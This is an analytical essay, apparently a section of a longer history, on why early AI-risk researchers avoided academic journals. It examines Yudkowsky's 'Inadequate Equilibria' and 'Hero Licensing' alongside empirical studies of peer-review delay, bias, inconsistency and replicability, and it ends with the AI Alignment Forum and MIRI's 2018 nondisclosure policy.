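The third source, which Yudkowsky considers the most important, is the bad equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each person is making the best choice given what everybody else is doing. For example, buyers and sellers both use a clumsy classified ads website because the other group is there. They might all prefer a better site, but anyone who moved first would have nobody to trade with.

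### Researchers, funders, journals and universities

Yudkowsky builds his model of academia in stages, starting with researchers who want citations. Suppose somebody in the field will take up any visible project that brings at least two citations per day of work. Someone will then soon take up a visible 40-day project that is expected to bring 80 citations. Suppose also that funders care only about doing good, and will pay for anything that adds a year of healthy life for $100. A project that adds 1,000 such years per dollar could still go undone if it would bring few citations. But a single researcher who cares more about health than citations can take it on, and a funder will pay for it.

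Next he supposes that the funders want prestige. He measures it in "microHawkings", or millionths of the prestige of being linked with Stephen Hawking. If some funder will always pay for 20 of these per dollar, then somebody will pay $50,000 for a whole Hawking:

50,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1

Yudkowsky argues that when a project would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige, an altruistic researcher can't find a funder for it, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. He concedes that the argument has gaps, since academia matches researchers with funders far less efficiently than a stock market matches buyers with sellers.

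*Inadequate Equilibria* uses a dialogue to explain why no journal, university or researcher gains by changing alone, since each is responding sensibly to the others. The most prestigious journals publish discoveries and won't print mere repeats of earlier experiments. An editor who required two independent replications of every result would lose the best papers to rival journals. A university that gave equal weight to papers in lesser journals would tend to hire weaker candidates, because the strong ones send their best results to the leading journals. A researcher who spends years on replication, or uses better but unfamiliar statistics, won't get hired.

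Yudkowsky thinks this also explains how publishers like Elsevier can charge so much for journals that unpaid academics edit and referee. Academics can leave these journals only if they leave together. In a few cases, a whole editorial board has resigned and founded a new journal, and the rest of the field has moved to it.

Yudkowsky uses the term Free Energy Fallacy for the hope that a newcomer can win simply by doing better work. He compares academia to a system that is supposed to cook omelettes and cooks them badly. The people inside are competing fiercely over other things, so a better omelette gains a newcomer little. He says journals screen papers by criteria such as the prestige of the author's institution and whether the style looks technically difficult. A good paper can fail without anyone being stupid or malicious. In 2002 he thought AI's leading academics couldn't recognise a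 sound theory, but in this model they may recognise one and have no time to spend on it.

The model is plausible, but Yudkowsky offers little evidence that real funders behave like the ones in it. One reader noticed that he asks readers to assume the prestige motive only "for the sake of a toy example" and then writes as though it were established. Another objected that many scientists had challenged their fields' unreliable results before any major funder helped them, which people who only followed their incentives wouldn't have done.

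In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Scott Aaronson calls the book a gem and applies its theory to his own field, theoretical computer science, which he thinks is less broken than most. The field has plenty of well-defined problems that an outsider can get credit for solving, and the work doesn't require expensive equipment. But he wonders why people outside the field invented Bitcoin and quantum computing, and whether his colleagues value impressive mathematics over simple new ideas. Some of them founded a conference to correct this, but it gradually became like all the others, as Yudkowsky's theory would predict.

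Aaronson also thinks Yudkowsky blames individuals too little. Aaronson says that in about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he ended up facing one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to.

### Two researchers and a neglected problem

An example with invented numbers shows how such an equilibrium holds. Ana and Ben each choose between a fashionable problem and an important one that nobody works on. The numbers are their career rewards, with Ana's first.

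| | Ben: fashionable | Ben: important |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: fashionable | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Ana: important | 1, 3 | 5, 5 |

If both work on the fashionable problem, each gets 3. If Ana switched alone, she would drop to 1, because nobody would be competent to referee her papers or interested in citing them. If both switch, each gets 5, and neither wants to go back. Both situations are stable, so the two can be stuck in the worse one even though they agree about which is better.

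Ana will switch if she is confident enough that Ben will. If she thinks he'll switch with probability q, the important problem is the better choice when

5q + 1(1 − q) > 3, which means q > 1/2

That's a modest requirement for two people who can talk to each other. But suppose a new field needs ten people besides Ana, and each has an independent 90% chance of joining. The chance that all ten join is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so she stays where she is.

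A public event can break the deadlock by making everybody expect the others to move. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have done this in 2014, when it gave AI researchers a respectable occasion to discuss AI risk. Outside money can also break the deadlock. If a charity offers Ana a reward of 4 for doing the important work, whatever Ben does, she no longer has to guess what he will choose.

### How Yudkowsky applied this to his institute

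Around 2015, on a trip to Europe, people who worked on existential risk asked Yudkowsky why he and his colleagues thought they could do better than academia. He answered that the institute relied on individual donations and had deliberately organised itself to avoid the pressure to "publish or perish". He told them that anyone who wants risky long-term research has to accept that their staff won't lead the competition for journal space. He felt that they heard only a claim that the institute was superior.

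This is Yudkowsky's plainest statement that staying out of the competition for journals was a policy. His stated reason was that competing would change what his staff worked on, which doesn't depend on how well referees judge papers. In the inequality pB − C > A, C then includes the important work that researchers give up to make their papers competitive. FHI's history gives his view some support, since the need for academic grants had pulled its researchers towards less relevant subjects.

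The answer fits the institute of 2015 much better than the institute of 2000. The early institute had patrons and hardly any staff who could be tempted by academic careers. By the time of the trip it was sending papers to conferences, so the policy he described was to avoid chasing journals but allowed submitting a paper that was ready anyway.

A commenter under Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everybody's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that people who see themselves as disinterested seekers of truth are sometimes right, and worth reading when they are. Yudkowsky's theory still applies to his own organisation, because researchers who leave journals for forums and donors still have incentives, which may be no better. A donor who can't follow a proof is in much the same position as a used-car buyer, and has to judge the institute by how confident and impressive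 it seems. Readers of the book described a similar problem on LessWrong, and one said the site rewards beautifully written posts that explain a single simple idea, while dense work like the institute's own papers gets little attention.

### Modest epistemology and its defenders

In the rest of the book, Yudkowsky attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should normally defer to experts. Its defenders point out that most people who think they know better than the experts are wrong, and that being wrong feels just like being right. They recommend the outside view, judging a case by how similar cases have turned out.

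Yudkowsky objects that the rule gives the same advice whether or not the experts deserve trust. He thinks it appeals to people who are anxious about failing or who want to keep low-ranking people from claiming too much status. He adds that he hasn't seen modest people accomplish more than others.

He is more modest in practice than this suggests. Most of the time he recommends picking a side in a dispute between experts, as he did over the Bank of Japan. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. He thinks a typical person can substantially improve on the world's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work each time, and that anyone who claims more than ten such achievements is a crackpot. Outside a few weak subfields, he almost never sees scholarship he could improve on.

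He also reports a bet that he lost. Physicists had searched 90% of the possible range of masses for the Higgs boson without finding it, and he bet $25 at even odds that they never would. If the odds that the particle existed started at 9 to 1, searching nine-tenths of the range in vain would bring them down to

9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to 1

or just under even. He was therefore betting that physicists' theories deserved less confidence than about 9 to 1. They found the particle in the last tenth, and he decided that he had underrated them.

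Alexander admired the book's account of how institutions fail but called its treatment of the outside view "basically a hit job". His father used to come home from sales presentations convinced he should buy a time-share. Each time, the family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he didn't buy. Modest people often succeed by avoiding mistakes, so asking what great deeds they have done is the wrong test. Alexander compared Yudkowsky's advice to a book that tells readers they are great at investing and should buy lots of stocks, which would be fine if the publisher delivered it only to Warren Buffett.

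Bayesian Investor's review, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), criticizes Yudkowsky for treating the outside view and one's own analysis of a case as rivals. Philip Tetlock, who studies what makes forecasters accurate, advises people to balance the two, and to look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique. The reviewer trusts Tetlock more on this subject, and thinks modesty does real harm in some areas but not in general.

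Modesty, in the sense of deferring to experts, is advice for people who must decide what to believe when they can't get their reasoning checked. An author with a finished argument can often send it to a specialist who knows the field's usual mistakes. Yudkowsky's case against modesty is therefore a weak reason for avoiding referees, who may be able to point out errors in the argument itself.

### "Hero Licensing"

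In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) applies the attack on modesty to his own career. He wrote most of this dialogue in 2014 and posted it as a supplement to the book. It is set in 2010, when a stranger called Pat Modesto finds him writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The story later became the most reviewed of more than 500,000 on its website. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives himself about a 10% chance of success on that scale, and Pat says 0.1% would be generous.

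Pat estimates that 90% of the 500,000 stories are bad and 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. If Yudkowsky can reach the top tenth of those, his chance of being first is 1 in 500, which Pat lowers to 1 in 1,000 to account for better stories on other sites. Yudkowsky replies that he has read the leading stories. Since he can see how good they are, he learns little more from the number of people writing stories.

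Pat then asks what Yudkowsky has done to justify such confidence, whether he has written any fan fiction before, and whether he has consulted established authors. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", meaning that people want someone to have enough status before attempting anything important, even though most people would earn that status through the attempt. His example is Einstein, who was a patent examiner when he wrote his great papers of 1905.

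A second critic, Maude Stevens, says that work on AI alignment can't be both important and neglected. She first claims that researchers on subjects such as technological unemployment already have it covered, then suggests that funders have studied and rejected it, and finally that they are sensibly waiting for a better moment. Yudkowsky asks where they published the analysis behind these decisions, and which funder would earn any less if the problem were important and everybody ignored it.

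Real people do reason like Maude. Karnofsky had assumed much the same about experts in 2012, but nothing suggests he did so to keep Yudkowsky in his place, and he changed his mind when he learned more. He was using a rule of thumb that usually works. Alexander makes the same point with the example of somebody who has never taken a mathematics class and claims to have solved P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. A person who doubts the proof may simply be making a good prediction.

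The success of the story is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue after the story had succeeded. He gave that outcome a 10% chance and Pat gave it 0.1%, so it would favour his estimate by 100 to 1, but only if somebody had picked this project as the test in advance. To his credit, he also reports in the book that a diet drink he designed after weeks of research didn't keep his weight down.

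In an exchange that bears directly on academic papers, the Yudkowsky of 2010 outrages Pat by having read only the first three Harry Potter books and looking up the rest on a fan website. Yudkowsky distinguishes reading a field's works to show respect from reading them for the knowledge you need, and says the first matters mainly for relations with gatekeepers. Many academics would agree that some citations are just courtesies, but an author can't tell which ones without reading the works. The institute's paper on unbounded delays, for instance, had overlooked earlier work on the same problem.

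### Telling a broken field from a sound one

Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can invent a reason why any institution must be failing, and that somebody who sees failure everywhere might as well be blind. Cynical explanations have to make predictions, like any others. For example, if babies were dying because their parents didn't care, parents wouldn't go to much trouble to save them, but some drove for hours every month to get the better formula from a hospital in Boston.

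The warning doesn't remove the main difficulty for someone whose own work a field has ignored. A broken field ignores good ideas, and a sound one ignores bad ideas, so the author has the same experience in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 outsiders' ideas is good. A sound field overlooks 20% of the good ideas and 99% of the bad ones, while a broken field overlooks 95% of the good ones and 99% of the bad. The odds that an ignored idea is good are then

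sound field: (1 × 0.20) ÷ (99 × 0.99) ≈ 1 to 490

broken field: (1 × 0.95) ÷ (99 × 0.99) ≈ 1 to 103

An author who proves that the field is broken has shown only that its silence is very weak evidence against an idea. The idea's probability returns to roughly the 1 in 100 it started with, and only the argument itself or a successful prediction can raise it.

Some evidence can separate the two cases. If a field also neglects a subject when an eminent insider raises it, as happened when I. J. Good raised the dangers of AI in 1965, the outsider's failings aren't the whole explanation. Reviews by people who have read the work are more informative than silence, and those the institute received in 2016 were mostly unenthusiastic, for specific reasons. So academics may have been wrong to neglect the dangers of AI for so long and still right to be unimpressed by some of the institute's proposed solutions.

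### The theory came after the habit

The book came out in November 2017, so it can't have caused the institute's absence from journals in the 2000s. By the time it was published, the institute had been publishing refereed conference papers for at least three years. Even the first draft of "Hero Licensing" came fourteen years after the institute's founding.

The book partly restates what Yudkowsky had long believed. In 2002 he complained that scientists win arguments by reputation before the experimental results are in, and the hero license is close to his 2008 essay about people who demanded a PhD. The theory of incentives looks newer, since he told Karnofsky in October 2013 that he had no firm theory of why academics fell short. He seems to have formed his low opinion of academia first and found much of the explanation later.

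This also affects how much weight to put on his advice, given the same year as the book, to "not subject yourself to any academic incentives". The phrase uses the vocabulary of the theory he had just written up, and he may not have thought of his choice in those terms when he first put his work on a website. The book could influence other people only from 2017. A young researcher choosing between a doctorate and a job at a donor-funded institute could then find in it a reasoned case for the job that didn't require a low opinion of any particular academic.

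## What studies of peer review have measured

Yudkowsky built the model of academia in *Inadequate Equilibria* largely from invented figures. Other researchers have measured many of the faults he described, and their results can be used to check how accurate the rationalists' low opinion of journals was. Its accuracy doesn't settle whether it kept anyone out of journals, since people act on mistaken beliefs as readily as on correct ones. Most of the measurements also came after 2012, too late to influence anyone's choices in the 2000s.

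### About a year from submission to print

Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, looked up the submission dates of 20 articles from late 2012 in each of 135 journals. On average, the articles appeared 12.2 months after submission. The table gives the averages for some of the nine fields.

| Field | Submission to acceptance | Acceptance to publication | Total |
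|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Arts and humanities | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All nine fields | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

Nearly half of the delay came after acceptance, when referees were no longer involved and papers were being typeset or waiting for a place in an issue. But the figures leave out time lost at journals that had already rejected the paper. They also cover only journals that print submission dates, and more than half of the journals in the sample came from two large publishers.

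Authors couldn't easily predict how long acceptance would take. Over half of the variation was between articles in the same journal, and only 12% was between fields. Some of the variation came from authors themselves, because the time to acceptance includes the time they spend revising.

Economics journals became much slower to accept papers in the decades before Yudkowsky started writing. Björk and Solomon cite an earlier study of five leading journals, where the time to acceptance rose from 8.7 months in 1970 to 20.7 months in 1999, mainly because editors asked for more rounds of revision. More recently, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Publishing Fast or Slow* (2024) puts the wait for acceptance in economics at about seven months, nearly two months less than 12 years earlier.

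So journals are slow, but a year is a small part of the thirty that physicists supposedly wasted in Yudkowsky's story about Jeffreyssai.

### When reviewers can see the author's name

The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, sent each of 500 papers to about four reviewers and showed the authors' names and employers to only half of the reviewers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the scores, using those from reviewers who saw no names as a measure of each paper's quality. When reviewers could see the names, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company by 2.10.

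A paper with a 25% chance of a favourable score has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.63 raises the chance to about 35%, and by 2.10 to about 41%. This is a sizeable advantage, though a good anonymous paper would still beat a poor one by a famous author.

The experiment also found that papers written mostly by academics had no measurable advantage over the rest (the odds multiplier was 1.07, well within what chance would produce). This result is less familiar but matters more for the Singularity Institute. Reviewers seem to have cared about eminence rather than whether the authors worked at a university. But the non-academic authors at a conference like this are often engineers at well-known companies, who have little in common with a self-taught writer at a small charity.

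Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, found a much larger effect with a single finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 submitted reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name couldn't affect who agreed to review. Each then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

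| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better, although the data were the same. This is very direct evidence for Yudkowsky's 2002 complaint that reputation wins arguments in science. The case is extreme, though, because few papers have a Nobel laureate's name on them. The evidence that reviewers penalize unknown authors was also weaker than the evidence that they favor famous ones. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review the paper were milder, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

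An older and weaker study comes closest to an outsider's situation. The psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them, under made-up names and institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". As Tomkins and colleagues recount, only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight, often citing serious flaws in method.

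This looks damning, but Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the real names for comparison. Suppose the journals were so selective that a second review would reject each paper 80% of the time, whoever wrote it. The chance of at least eight rejections out of nine would then be

9 × 0.8^8 × 0.2 + 0.8^9 ≈ 0.44

The result could therefore come from prejudice against obscure institutions, from ordinary inconsistency, or from both.

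In a larger experiment, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to anonymous or named review between 1987 and 1989. Authors outside academia, foreign authors and those at middling universities had more success when reviewers knew who they were. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way. Many of the non-academics were probably credentialed economists at central banks and government agencies.

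Some evidence suggests that anonymous review helps newcomers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and finds that first-time contributors write a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers can see authors' names. Anonymity works less well when it is optional. The Living Library's *Nudging Science Towards Fairer Evaluations* describes a study of 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals that strongly encouraged authors to hide their names. More prestigious first authors were less likely to hide theirs, so reviewers can take a missing name as a weak sign that the author isn't famous.

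Anonymity would have protected Yudkowsky only partly. A referee who searched for "Friendly AI" would have found his website at once.

### Unusual ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how experts treat novelty by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, producing 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or what other evaluators thought.

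Moderate novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialty. The evaluators closest to a proposal's topic scored it about 1.1 points lower on a 10-point scale than the most distant ones did, and great novelty lowered scores by a similar amount.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators to proposals at random, but they couldn't randomize how novel each proposal was. They tried hard to rule out other explanations, but couldn't exclude the possibility that very novel projects are worse bets on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down. The lower scores fit the rationalists' complaint but don't prove that the evaluators made a mistake.

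Journals seem to treat novelty better. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained records of more than 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected papers. They counted a manuscript as novel if some of the journals it cited rarely appear together in reference lists, and as conventional if its typical pair of cited journals often appears together, so a manuscript could be both.

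The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and their average acceptance rate was 32%. This is evidence against the charge that journals shut out new ideas. But they accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional. Papers that put an unusual combination into a mostly familiar setting did best, though *Cell*, the most famous of the journals, preferred less conventional work. Manuscripts that drew on a wide range of journals did somewhat worse.

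These results fit Muehlhauser's 2011 advice to place each new argument among existing ones better than they fit Yudkowsky's pessimism. This method couldn't score "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" because the paper cited nothing. Breadth would also have counted against a paper on AI risk that combined philosophy, economics and computer science.

Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that journals and grant panels might differ because the author of a finished paper has results to persuade a sceptic, while a grant applicant has only a plan. A 2008 argument about machines that nobody had built was more like a plan, so the grant experiment may be a better guide to its reception.

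Readers can be slow to take up a new idea even after referees have approved it. The World Economic Forum (2016) summarised a study of 773,311 articles from 2001, in which highly novel papers, about 11% of the total, often went years with few citations.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, did this with 170 of 1,678 submissions, and they revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%.

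In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger experiment from 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers without knowing that the other existed.

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B did not |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A did not | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, but the rate was higher among the papers they accepted. Committee B rejected 107 of the 206 papers that committee A accepted, and committee A rejected 96 that committee B accepted. About half of the conference's programme therefore depended on which reviewers the papers were assigned.

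If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same average rate, 22.7%, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

of them. Real reviewing therefore removed about a third of the disagreement that pure chance would produce. The table flatters the committees slightly, because 118 of the 580 papers in the last cell are ones that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rises to 203 out of 764, or 27%.

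*Publishing Without Journals* (2026), which proposes replacing journals with an open archive, calls this kind of process closer to "a noisy lottery" than to a measurement. It cites a study from 2000 in which reviewers in clinical neuroscience agreed barely more often than chance. "Lottery" is a slight overstatement for NeurIPS, where a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. The committees detected some differences in quality, but they were bad at choosing among decent papers. When they selected the best papers for talks and special mention, one chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

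Newer studies mostly confirm this. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, to simulate what a second committee would have decided each year from 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement was 20% to 25%. When tested against the 2021 experiment, the method somewhat overestimated committees' consistency, so the true figure may be higher. Submissions grew about 24-fold over the period, but Huang found no robust evidence that decisions had become more random. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

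*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agreed with each other more than human committees did, so AI reviewers may be more consistent. This doesn't show that they are more accurate, because committees that rejected every paper would also agree with each other.

Randomness is a poor reason to avoid peer review, because it affects professors as well as outsiders and persistence helps overcome it. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Each accepted about 23%, but 302 papers, or 34%, were accepted by at least one. An author who resubmitted an unchanged paper would therefore have had a considerably better chance of acceptance. The randomness also means that a single rejection or acceptance is weak evidence of an idea's quality.

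Authors aren't better judges of their own work. In a survey at the same conference, the typical author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time. The survey suggests that researchers need someone else to check their reasoning, although Yudkowsky wanted them to rely on it more.

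### Published results that don't hold up

The rationalists' most serious charge was that academic science weighs evidence badly. The best test so far comes from SCORE, an American research programme of 865 researchers. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They got a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 49% of the papers. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats.

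A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second study may differ in some way that matters. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 measures. But referees had approved all of these papers, and the evidence for many of them was clearly weaker than it looked. Most referees probably couldn't have checked the calculations either. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers.

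SCORE also asked people to predict which findings would replicate. One team had groups discuss each claim in a structured way, and another had people bet on the outcomes in a prediction market. On their best measures, the groups were right 76% of the time and the market 78%. Guessing the same answer for every paper would have been right about half the time. Three automated systems didn't predict the results consistently well.

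These forecasts support the rationalists better than any other result here. Yudkowsky thought scientists should attach probabilities to their theories. A market price can serve as a probability, but journals don't publish anything similar. People could often tell unreliable findings from reliable ones, yet the journals had published both, which is the kind of failure he described in *Inadequate Equilibria*.

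However, the findings all come from statistical studies of people. A paper on AI risk in 2008 would have contained a philosophical argument or mathematics, and a referee can check each step of either without collecting new data.

### What an unknown author could have expected in 2008

Suppose somebody without a degree or a reputation had written a competent paper on the dangers of AI in 2008, with proper references. A rough guess is a 15% chance of acceptance at each suitable journal. If the decisions were independent and the author was willing to try five journals, the chance of publishing it somewhere would be

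1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 56%

Trying all five journals would take about three years if each took about seven months, the average time to acceptance in the arts and humanities. If the WSDM multiplier of 1.63 also applied to final decisions, a famous co-author would raise the chance of acceptance to about 22% at each journal and about 72% over all five.

The estimate depends on the 15% figure being accurate. It is also probably too optimistic, because it treats journals' decisions as independent, and referees at different journals may well make the same objection. It still suggests that the author could get published, though this involved a long wait, some unfairness and a lot of luck. Three years would have seemed very long to anyone who shared Yudkowsky's sense of urgency, but readers could have had a preprint in the meantime.

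Papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results now have an easier route into peer review. NeurIPS opened its first track for these position papers in 2025 and described the response as overwhelming (NeurIPS, 2025). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that 743 of the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, were to its equivalent track.

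These studies offer the least evidence about people like Yudkowsky. Björk and Solomon give no separate figure for philosophy, and the experiments on bias took place in computer science, economics, finance, medicine and psychology. None of those experiments reports separate results for authors with no affiliation. Tomkins and colleagues put such authors in the same category as company employees, and Huber and colleagues deliberately used two people from one university. The NeurIPS experiments compared only verdicts and did not measure how much a paper improves when its author answers the referees. A useful report can lead to that improvement even when the verdict is close to random.

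### Whether forums do better

Forums are faster than journals, but they may be just as biased and inconsistent. Their readers usually know who wrote a post, so the preference for famous authors that appeared at WSDM could easily affect forums too. A newcomer's post may get no comments, so the author doesn't learn whether the idea was bad or nobody read it.

A direct test would send the same papers to referees and to a forum, then check years later whose judgements had held up. The closest comparison is in the grant experiment, where Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals twice, first by the average score from all assigned evaluators and then by the scores of those who knew each subject best. A proposal's position differed by about 32 places on average between the two rankings. The specialists appeared to be better at telling the strongest proposals apart, and Boudreau and colleagues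 doubt that averaging more opinions can make up for what non-specialists miss. All the evaluators were medical researchers, so the gap between a specialist and an ordinary forum reader could be wider.

The prediction market in SCORE is better evidence for the judgment of crowds. But its participants had to make numerical forecasts about specific claims, and replications later showed whether they were right. Readers who upvote an essay on the future of AI rarely have their judgment tested this way.

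In 2006, *Nature* tried a review process more like a forum, in which readers could comment on submitted papers. Björk and Solomon report that the trial was deemed a failure.

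## Forums, withheld results and new forms of review, 2018 to 2026

From 2018, AI safety researchers relied on readers' comments far more than *Nature* had in its failed trial. By then many of them had doctorates or jobs at well-known laboratories, and donors were paying for much of the work. If the early researchers had been absent from journals mainly because they lacked credentials and money, publishing on websites should have started to become less common.

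### A forum instead of a journal

The AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, and LessWrong's programmers ran it. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) said that one of the main goals was to make it easier for newcomers to start technical research. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) said that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to build up a field, but that a well-designed forum now offered more. It said a forum could publish immediately and use readers' votes in place of referees, and it put "peer review" in quotation marks when applying the term to voting.

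The team preferred a different medium but didn't claim that academics reason badly. They built the site partly for researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the universities.

The people who built the forum also restricted who could post. In 2021 only 50 to 100 members could post directly, and working on alignment professionally wasn't enough to earn membership. Anyone else's submission went into a queue, where the moderators promised a decision within three days and at least a sentence of explanation for a refusal. A refused post still appeared on LessWrong, though it lost some expert readers. The forum's builders evidently didn't object to gatekeeping if it was quick and the gatekeepers knew the subject.

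In its first three years, the forum gathered about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of about 4.5 comments per post. That average can't show how many posts got a careful reading from someone able to find their mistakes.

### MIRI keeps its results private

Less than a month after the forum opened, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. Soares (2018) called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update*. Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

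Soares said the institute's aim was "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but needn't confuse a student today, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. He thought ideas such as "optimization" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700.

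Soares worried that clearer concepts might also help people build more powerful AI, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain when this would happen. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for a calculation instead of one rounded answer. It makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so nobody needs to keep it secret. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the invention of modern machine learning. If a theory of safe AI were like interval arithmetic, the institute should publish it as widely as possible, but if it were more like probability theory, publishing could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Soares didn't think anyone could reliably tell in advance which kind of insight they had.

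The worry also made some researchers shy away from ideas they might later regret sharing. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares added that the institute was in a hurry and that explaining half-finished ideas took time, an argument from urgency that had hardly changed since 2002.

These reasons count against blog posts as much as against journals, so neither a preference for forums nor distrust of referees can explain the policy. Soares did complain in a footnote that he knew of no academic venue in AI for a paper whose main result was that its authors were now a little less confused. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. He apologised that the papers he had written for academics did not explain well what had originally confused him. Open Philanthropy's reviewers, who couldn't see the purpose of some of the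 institute's mathematics, would probably have agreed that the papers explained this badly.

The policy also complicates the idea that money leads to papers, because better funding helped the institute write papers from 2013 onwards and then made it easier to do without them. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and attract donors, and he said these drawbacks were why the institute hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it needed new donors less urgently. In the inequality pB − C > A, B had included the money that visible work brought in, so B fell when the institute became richer.

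Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with his experiments on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. On this view, most scientists can skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, although Maxwell himself found the equations by reading Faraday. Under MIRI's policy, an outsider with Maxwell's ability would have had to get in touch or join the staff. Soares invited such people to do so and admitted that the loss of collaboration was a real drawback.

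The decision was less eccentric than it might look, because OpenAI's charter already said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, welcomed the decision as a source of evidence about what happens when a research group withholds its results.

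In the same season, however, MIRI listed recent public work and a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors on "The Inner Alignment Problem". With its 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024), the organisation moved away from technical research towards policy and public outreach. Outsiders still can't judge the results it kept private, even if they would like to defend them.

### Counting posts and papers

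Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected the field's writing for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) and found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv, about three posts for every paper. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The ratio is only a rough guide to how far researchers avoided referees, because the collection misses some papers from after 2019, a post can be a few paragraphs long, and many preprints are never peer reviewed. *Unintentional AI safety research* mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents said they shared research mainly on the forum.

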